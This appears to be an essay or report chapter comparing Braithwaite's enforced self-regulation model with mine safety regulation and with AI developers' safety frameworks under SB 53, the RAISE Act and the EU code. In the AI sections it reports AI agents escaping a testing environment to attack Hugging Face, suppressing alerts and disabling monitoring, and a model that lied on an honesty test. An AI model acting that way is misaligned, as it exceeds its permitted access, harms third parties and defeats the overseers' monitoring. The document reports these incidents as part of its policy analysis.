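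The agency later introduced new checklists and reviewed plans more often. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *MSHA Has Improved Its Roof Control Plan Review and Monitoring Process* (2013) examined 176 of the 3,483 roof plans and revisions that the agency had reviewed in two years. In 31 of the files, the records supporting the decision were missing or incomplete. Only two of the twelve districts had all 20 controls in their procedures, though the average had risen from 14 to 16. The agency replied that these were administrative problems and that roof accidents had declined.

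Districts rejected 20 of the 176 submissions and operators withdrew another 13, so approval was not automatic. But the workload was large, because each district had to review an average of about 145 roof plans or revisions a year, as well as plans for ventilation and other hazards.

### Upper Big Branch and the failure to escalate

On April 5, 2010, an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The governor appointed an independent panel to investigate. According to a summary of the panel's findings on The Pump Handle, a blog with a contributor on the panel's team, a small methane fire became a huge explosion because the company had let coal dust build up for miles. The ventilation, the water sprays and the spreading of rock dust, which makes coal dust less explosive, were all inadequate.

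Federal inspectors had noticed many of the problems. They issued 57 citations for ventilation in 2009, and in the year before the disaster they cited the mine dozens of times for violating its ventilation plan. The agency could also declare that a mine had a pattern of violations. Miners would then have to leave the affected area after any further serious violation within 90 days. The agency did not use this power at any mine until April 2011. It could also impose fines of up to $220,000 for "flagrant" violations, and had done so more than 125 times at coal mines in five years, but never at Upper Big Branch. Massey routinely contested its fines, and had paid only a third of the penalties proposed for the mine between 2000 and 2009.

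In the 1992 book's terms, the agency kept repeating a mild sanction instead of moving up the enforcement pyramid to harsher ones. Detection had largely worked, but public enforcement failed.

Internal policing also failed. The company's examiners did not promptly record hazards and get them fixed. Gina Johnson, whose husband Dean died in the explosion, told investigators that he had complained about the ventilation a dozen times to the head of the Massey subsidiary that ran the mine. When Dean shut down a section for lack of air, that executive reportedly threatened to fire him unless he restarted it within minutes. The citations show that Massey broke its approved plan, but not whether the plan was good enough.

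Supporters of enforced self-regulation can answer that American mine law still lacked the model's independent compliance group. This defence is stronger for Upper Big Branch than for Crandall Canyon, where the agency itself approved the faulty design. Even at Upper Big Branch, the agency already knew about dozens of violations, and more reports from inside the company would have helped only if officials had acted on them.

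Some of the panel's recommendations resembled Braithwaite's proposals. A committee of the company's board would certify every quarter that its mines obeyed the law, and members who negligently or wilfully gave a false certificate would face criminal penalties. The agency could also revoke a reckless operator's ventilation plan, after giving the operator a few days to object.

### Research on companies' own rules and controls

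Disasters are a biased sample, because nobody investigates the thousands of plans under which no roof falls. Braithwaite (2022), in *Maximal Accountability with Minimally Sufficient Punishment*, listed coal mining deaths per ton and death rates in international aviation among the harms that countries had substantially reduced by investing in accountability. Both industries use company-specific rules, but they also have inspectors, uniform rules and improved machinery, so the falling death rates cannot show how much the company-specific rules contributed.

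Gunningham and Sinclair's *Regulation and the Role of Trust* (2009) examines what happened when mine inspectors in New South Wales became much tougher. In 1996 four miners at the Gretley colliery broke through into old, flooded workings and drowned. The inspectorate had relied on advice and persuasion, but political pressure after the disaster led it to prosecute companies and individual managers. The researchers conducted 151 interviews at 13 mine sites belonging to three companies, with managers and workers in roughly equal numbers. They also interviewed corporate managers, ten inspectors and eight union officials.

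The researchers concluded that the old approach could lead to capture, but that the new one also did damage. Companies withheld information from inspectors, and fear of prosecution inhibited their own accident investigations. This supports Braithwaite's concern that internal inspectors stop being frank if the government can use their reports against the company. But the study concerned enforcement styles rather than rules written by companies. The researchers also had no reliable safety data from before the disaster, so they could not show whether the loss of trust led to more injuries.

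Settlements between American prosecutors and companies provide some figures on compulsory internal compliance. In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors suspend charges while the company carries out promised reforms. In a non-prosecution agreement, they file no charges if it does so. Braithwaite cited research by the law professors Jennifer Arlen and Marcel Kahan, who found that more than 80 percent of such agreements required changes to compliance programmes. But in data collected by another law professor, Brandon Garrett, only 55 of 255 agreements led companies to evaluate whether their programmes worked.

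Australian nursing homes had a legal duty to have infection control plans and carry them out, but not all of them did. According to Braithwaite, the 90 percent of homes with no COVID-19 deaths in 2020 had complied, while the few with many deaths had overwhelmingly ignored their duties. The contrast probably exaggerates the effect of the plans, because homes that the virus never reached would have had no deaths either way. Australia did not prosecute any nursing home company over these failures, even though people had died, which makes the duty hard to take seriously.

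Some evidence supports another part of the 1982 proposal, which would have based minimum standards on the performance of the best companies. Japan rewarded car makers that set new benchmarks for cleaner technology, and required competitors to license that technology if they could not do better. Braithwaite cited the political scientist John Mikler's finding that Japan cut car emissions faster than the United States or Europe, although its enforcement was less punitive. Japan did not ask each company to write its own rules, so the case supports this method of setting standards rather than the whole model.

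### Whether internal compliance is genuine

Companies now employ large numbers of compliance staff, and critics doubt that many of them prevent crime. The American law professor Miriam Baer compares the compliance business to a used-car market full of "lemons", or bad cars. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one will not pay a fair price for the good one, so honest sellers leave. Regulators similarly struggle to tell an effective compliance programme from a worthless one, especially if they check documents without visiting the company, so a firm can get the same credit for a cheap programme as for a good one. Eugene Soltes, who studies corporate misconduct, adds that compliance staff may even help executives find loopholes and hide offences.

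This is a serious objection to enforced self-regulation, because officials who cannot judge a compliance group's work cannot know when to intervene.

Braithwaite's own experience with nursing homes supports the objection. His research team had encouraged the growth of a consultancy business to help homes improve their care. Some consultants brought checklists, made a few short-term changes and ran a poor survey to show that residents were satisfied. Inspectors found the same problems on their next visit.

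Braithwaite replied to Baer that regulators can repair such a market. They can publish evaluations of the reforms a home or company has promised, so that residents, families and rival consultants can challenge false claims. They can also prosecute companies that corrupt their compliance staff, and pay informants a share of the fine. He still accepted an argument for keeping internal reports confidential when they concern problems unknown to the regulator, but he saw none for reports a company produces because the regulator has already caught it breaking the law. These measures depend on outsiders having the knowledge and motivation to check a company's claims. Families can often see whether a nursing home has improved, but few outsiders can judge a drug trial or the design of a mine.

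The drug company Pfizer's record suggests that repeated promises to reform may achieve little. Pfizer signed an agreement with the American authorities to reform its compliance, offended again and signed another. After whistleblowers revealed further offences, it negotiated a third, followed by a deferred prosecution agreement over alleged corruption in eight countries. In 2020 the Justice Department began investigating possible new breaches in Russia and China. Braithwaite suggested that governments hesitate to punish such companies severely because the companies hold patents on life-saving drugs. If he is right, the severe penalties at the top of the pyramid are not a credible threat to them.

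In the 1980s Braithwaite told journalists that the worst days of crime in the drug industry were over. In a 2014 interview, Corporate Crime Reporter's *John Braithwaite on Corporate Crime in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, he said, "I may have been wrong in the 1980s." He still suspected that matters had been improving then, but was convinced that they had since become much worse. One reason was that marketing executives had gained power while medical staff had lost it. Another was that industry's share of funding for American biomedical research had risen from 32 percent in 1980 to 62 percent in 2000, and industry-funded trials were about four times as likely to report positive results as independent ones.

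By 2022 Braithwaite had made an exception for manufacturing quality, and he listed the decline in impure drugs among the successes of regulation. Much of the evidence for strong compliance groups in his original proposal came from quality control in drug production. A contaminated batch can injure customers and embarrass the company, so management has its own reasons to support the inspectors. But a misleading trial or advertisement may increase sales for years before anyone discovers the harm. The success of internal inspectors in factories is therefore weak evidence that they could control research or marketing.

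Braithwaite still wanted internal compliance to produce most obedience to the law, but said it would not work unless companies faced consequences for neglecting it. In the worst cases, he thought the government should take over a company or force its sale to ethical managers. He also wanted employees to have a legal duty to report serious breaches. If a superior did not act on a report, the employee would have to take it to the board's audit committee, and the superior could face criminal charges. In 1982 he had preferred that the compliance director report to the agency. He now also relied on rewards to bring information out of companies, because whistleblowing usually ended a person's career and earlier reforms had made little difference.

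## AI developers' safety frameworks compared with the model, 2020 to 2026

Several AI developers wrote safety rules for themselves before any law required it. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, Anthropic its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google and xAI their own versions. A framework typically names a severe risk, such as help with building a biological weapon, sets the level of capability at which the company will act, and lists the safeguards it will then apply. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by a Washington think tank, 20 leading companies have signed commitments of this kind, which date from a May 2024 summit in Seoul. This was voluntary self-regulation, but California later required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes the law as an attempt to convert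 voluntary corporate commitments into public accountability.

The reasons for letting developers write their own rules are close to Braithwaite's. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, argued that detailed government rules for the most advanced AI would quickly become outdated. They assumed that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, but that their incentives differ from the public interest. They also assumed that regulators, with their limited expertise, can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules, and ratification depends on this assumption. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe a similar division of labour in California, where companies design their own risk management and public bodies check their claims.

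Events in 2026 cast some doubt on how much developers know. That July, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped OpenAI's testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that the attack lasted roughly two and a half days. By OpenAI's own account, it learned what its agents had done only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The drug companies Braithwaite studied could generally find out who was responsible for a violation when they wanted to. OpenAI did not know there was anything to investigate, although it still understood its systems better than any agency did.

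### What AI authors have taken from Braithwaite

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2020) cite Braithwaite in a survey of existing methods of regulation. They treat enforced self-regulation as another name for management-based regulation, in which a firm must assess its own risks and write a plan for managing them, and faces a penalty if it departs from the plan. They say such plans "might need approval" from government or a private certifier. Approval was the essential, central step in Braithwaite's model, so their definition includes schemes that his would exclude.

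Clark and Hadfield then proposed a different system, in which government would set the outcomes it wanted and companies would have to buy regulatory services from private regulators licensed and overseen by government. They accepted the premise that regulation should use industry's expertise, but objected that self-regulation lacks political accountability. Schuett and colleagues draw on a wider literature that includes meta-regulation, a related approach in which government oversees how companies regulate themselves.

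Lawmakers could draw on the frameworks that companies had already published, which were a closer model than Braithwaite's 1982 proposal. A resemblance between the AI laws and that proposal therefore does not show that lawmakers borrowed from him.

### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect at the start of 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers the most powerful models. Companies choose whether to sign the code, but the EU's AI Act is binding, and a company that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

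| Element of the model | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | Each large developer | Each large developer | Each signatory |
| Who approves them | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody in advance; the EU's AI Office receives them and can demand changes later |
| Public comment before approval | None | None | None on individual frameworks |
| Minimum standards | A list of topics to cover | A similar list | Four named risks to assess, and required procedures |
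| Penalty for breaching one's own rules | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | None for the breach as such; up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover for violating the AI Act |
| Independent compliance group | Not required; the developer describes its internal governance | Not required; similar description | Internal audit, with risk monitoring kept apart from product development |
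| Duty to report overruling | None; some whistleblowers have protection | None | None; signatories may not retaliate against whistleblowers |
| Public inspection | No routine audits; the state receives risk summaries and incident reports | No routine audits; the state receives incident reports within 72 hours | The AI Office can demand documents and test models |
| Changing the rules | Publish the new version and the reasons within 30 days | Similar | Send the new version and the reasons to the AI Office |

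No official in California or New York can reject a framework for being too weak. Under California's SB 53, a framework must cover the topics on the state's list, but a company can cover all of them and promise very little. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, slightly overstated companies' freedom when he said of the law, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." Like SB 53, the oil spill law that Braithwaite cited enforced plans that no agency had approved.

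The European code comes closer to the ratification that Braithwaite's model calls for. Since August 2026 the European Commission, which houses the AI Office, has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models and to order a company to restrict or withdraw one. Officials who find a framework inadequate can force a change. But a company does not need their approval before it releases a model, and its framework remains in effect if the AI Office does nothing.

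According to CSIS, California's legislators added a duty to hire a third-party evaluator to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it from the final text, and New York's legislators dropped a similar duty after fierce opposition. Both laws now require developers only to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Illinois made outside evaluation compulsory in SB 315, and the European code calls for it in most cases. An outside evaluator is more independent than an employee, though still paid by the developer, and sees less of what happens inside the company.

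Braithwaite's model requires a compliance director to report, whereas SB 53 protects certain employees who choose to. An employee with no legal duty to report cannot tell colleagues that the law required it, and so bears the whole risk of speaking. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed the group of people who qualify for protection.

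The list of minimum requirements also has gaps. A developer must report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack on Hugging Face caused neither. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called the omission a mistake.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

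In its original policy, Anthropic promised that if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, the company would put matching safeguards in place or pause. The third version, released in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause development when the company could not meet its safety thresholds. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a critical account for the Midas Project, quotes Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the policy. He said the old version had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", but he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under that pressure.

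His remark points to a difference from the drug factories, where a company president could let the quality control director destroy a batch because the loss was small. An AI developer that pauses could lose its place in the market, so the people who measure a model's capabilities know that an unwelcome result may be ruinous.

SB 53 did not prevent the change. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic had published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with it. Gallagher describes this document as much less detailed, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. The more detailed policy remained voluntary. Even if the compliance framework had included the promise to pause, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing the new text and its reasons for the change.

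An agency with the power to ratify could have compared the two documents and asked why the safeguards in one were missing from the other. It could have sent the compliance framework back, and Anthropic would have needed its consent for later changes. Even so, this might not have preserved the promise to pause. A company may never make such a promise to an agency that can enforce it, and if officials treat voluntary policies as proof of what a company can do, companies will put less in them.

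Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Under Braithwaite's model, a legislature could address this with an overarching standard requiring every developer's framework to include a pause at a given threshold. Ratification would then hold all developers to the same minimum instead of penalizing the most cautious one. Competitors outside the legislature's jurisdiction would still be free to continue.

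### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

The main allegation that a developer broke its own legally required framework is against OpenAI. In May 2026 the company published a Frontier Governance Framework under SB 53, in which it said it would assess each new model for four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each risk the model would receive a tier from one to three, with matching safeguards. The European code requires signatories to assess the same four risks, which suggests that a public minimum standard helped shape the framework.

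Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers in the safety reports for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations of the law. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the newer models under its older Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical" for cyberattacks, the highest level. But the Midas Project pointed out that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control.

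Braithwaite's argument for company-specific rules works well here, because a prosecutor can compare the company's promise with its safety reports without having to prove that a model is unsafe. OpenAI may have assigned the missing tiers privately, and an inspector with access to its internal records could find out quickly.

Ratification might have prevented the dispute. Before approving the framework, an agency would have had reason to ask how it related to the older one, which document governed a release, and where the tiers would appear. The size of the penalty would have been a separate problem, since three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million and Gallagher gives the company's valuation as $730 billion.

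On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The title page of his complaint cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. He alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI had admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company answered that every major laboratory has identified the same challenge, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

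The attorney general also complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If he is right, the state had to fight after the attack for records that Braithwaite's agency would have seen in routine audits. Better access to records would not have been enough if OpenAI itself had missed the warning signs. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. Boone adds that agents inside OpenAI had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. Braithwaite's compliance groups disciplined employees who feared for their jobs, but an AI agent has no job to lose, so a compliance group at an AI company would have to concentrate on the testing environment and the people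 who approve its use.

### Would approval suit AI?

Approving safety frameworks is more practical than approving mine plans was, because far fewer companies are involved. Gallagher cites a count of 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, while the American mine agency had to review thousands of roof plans. Even if each framework took 1,000 person-days to review, over thirty times as long as an unusual mine plan, a dozen would need only about fifty officials for a year. The problem Braithwaite identified with small firms also matters less, because SB 53 requires frameworks only from the largest developers.

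An agency would find it harder to decide what to approve for AI companies than for mines. Braithwaite could base a minimum standard on injury rates, since every mine had them. The American AI laws define catastrophe by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and companies have no comparable record of such events. An agency would have to judge tests and safeguards instead, and experts disagree about those. When OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it argued that certain safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, but said it had no robust way to measure that ability. Two outside critics thought OpenAI's framework plainly required the safeguards.

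Company-written thresholds also invite the evasion Braithwaite feared. In August 2025 xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later, by Gallagher's account, it released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time on the test, and said the threshold did not apply to coding models. An agency reviewing the draft rule could have asked which models it covered. Officials would have found it harder to judge whether the test was a good measure of honesty.

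Governments have some of the necessary expertise. CSIS reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, has agreements with five companies to evaluate their models before release. These agreements are voluntary. An agency without its own tests would depend on the developer's evidence, as mine safety officials depended on the company's modelling at Crandall Canyon.

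The possible scale of harm is a reason for an agency to approve frameworks in advance, since a fine may come too late. In a separate suit against five developers, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes a warning from Anthropic's stock market filing that the insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. No penalty could make a company pay for harm on that scale. But an agency that approves a framework has not checked that each model is safe, or that the company will follow the framework under commercial pressure.

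### Uniform rules, licences and private regulators

Uniform rules would prevent companies from choosing lenient standards and would protect cautious developers from being undercut. Schuett and colleagues thought regulation should start with broad principles and close oversight, then probably become more rule-based as knowledge improved. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the present state laws, arguing that compulsory transparency suits a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules. Both positions are compatible with a few fixed limits, and Braithwaite himself wanted a national limit on coal dust that no mine could negotiate.

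California's government moved toward such limits in November 2026, after OpenAI had asked for additions to SB 53, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. The recommendations, which are not law, would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Hadfield was one of the experts who advised on the plan. If developers kept writing their own frameworks above that baseline, California would have something like Braithwaite's overarching standards, and independent verifiers would do part of the agency's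 work.

Licensing would go further, because officials would have to approve each model before its release. According to CSIS, OpenAI called for licensing of the most powerful models in 2023. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and the White House briefly considered government review of such models before release. The executive order that followed in June set up only a voluntary framework, under which companies can give the government early access. Approving a model is a stronger safeguard than approving a rulebook, but officials must repeat it for each release.

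An industry body could write the standards instead. Gallagher points to American accounting, where a private board of experts writes the rules and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. She argues that audits alone would achieve little, because a company can design a framework that is easy to pass. Clark and Hadfield's licensed regulators would compete to find better methods, which a single board might not do. But they would also compete for customers among the companies they regulate, and might win them by being lenient. Clark and Hadfield acknowledged the risk of capture, and cited the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as warnings about relying on private firms for public oversight.
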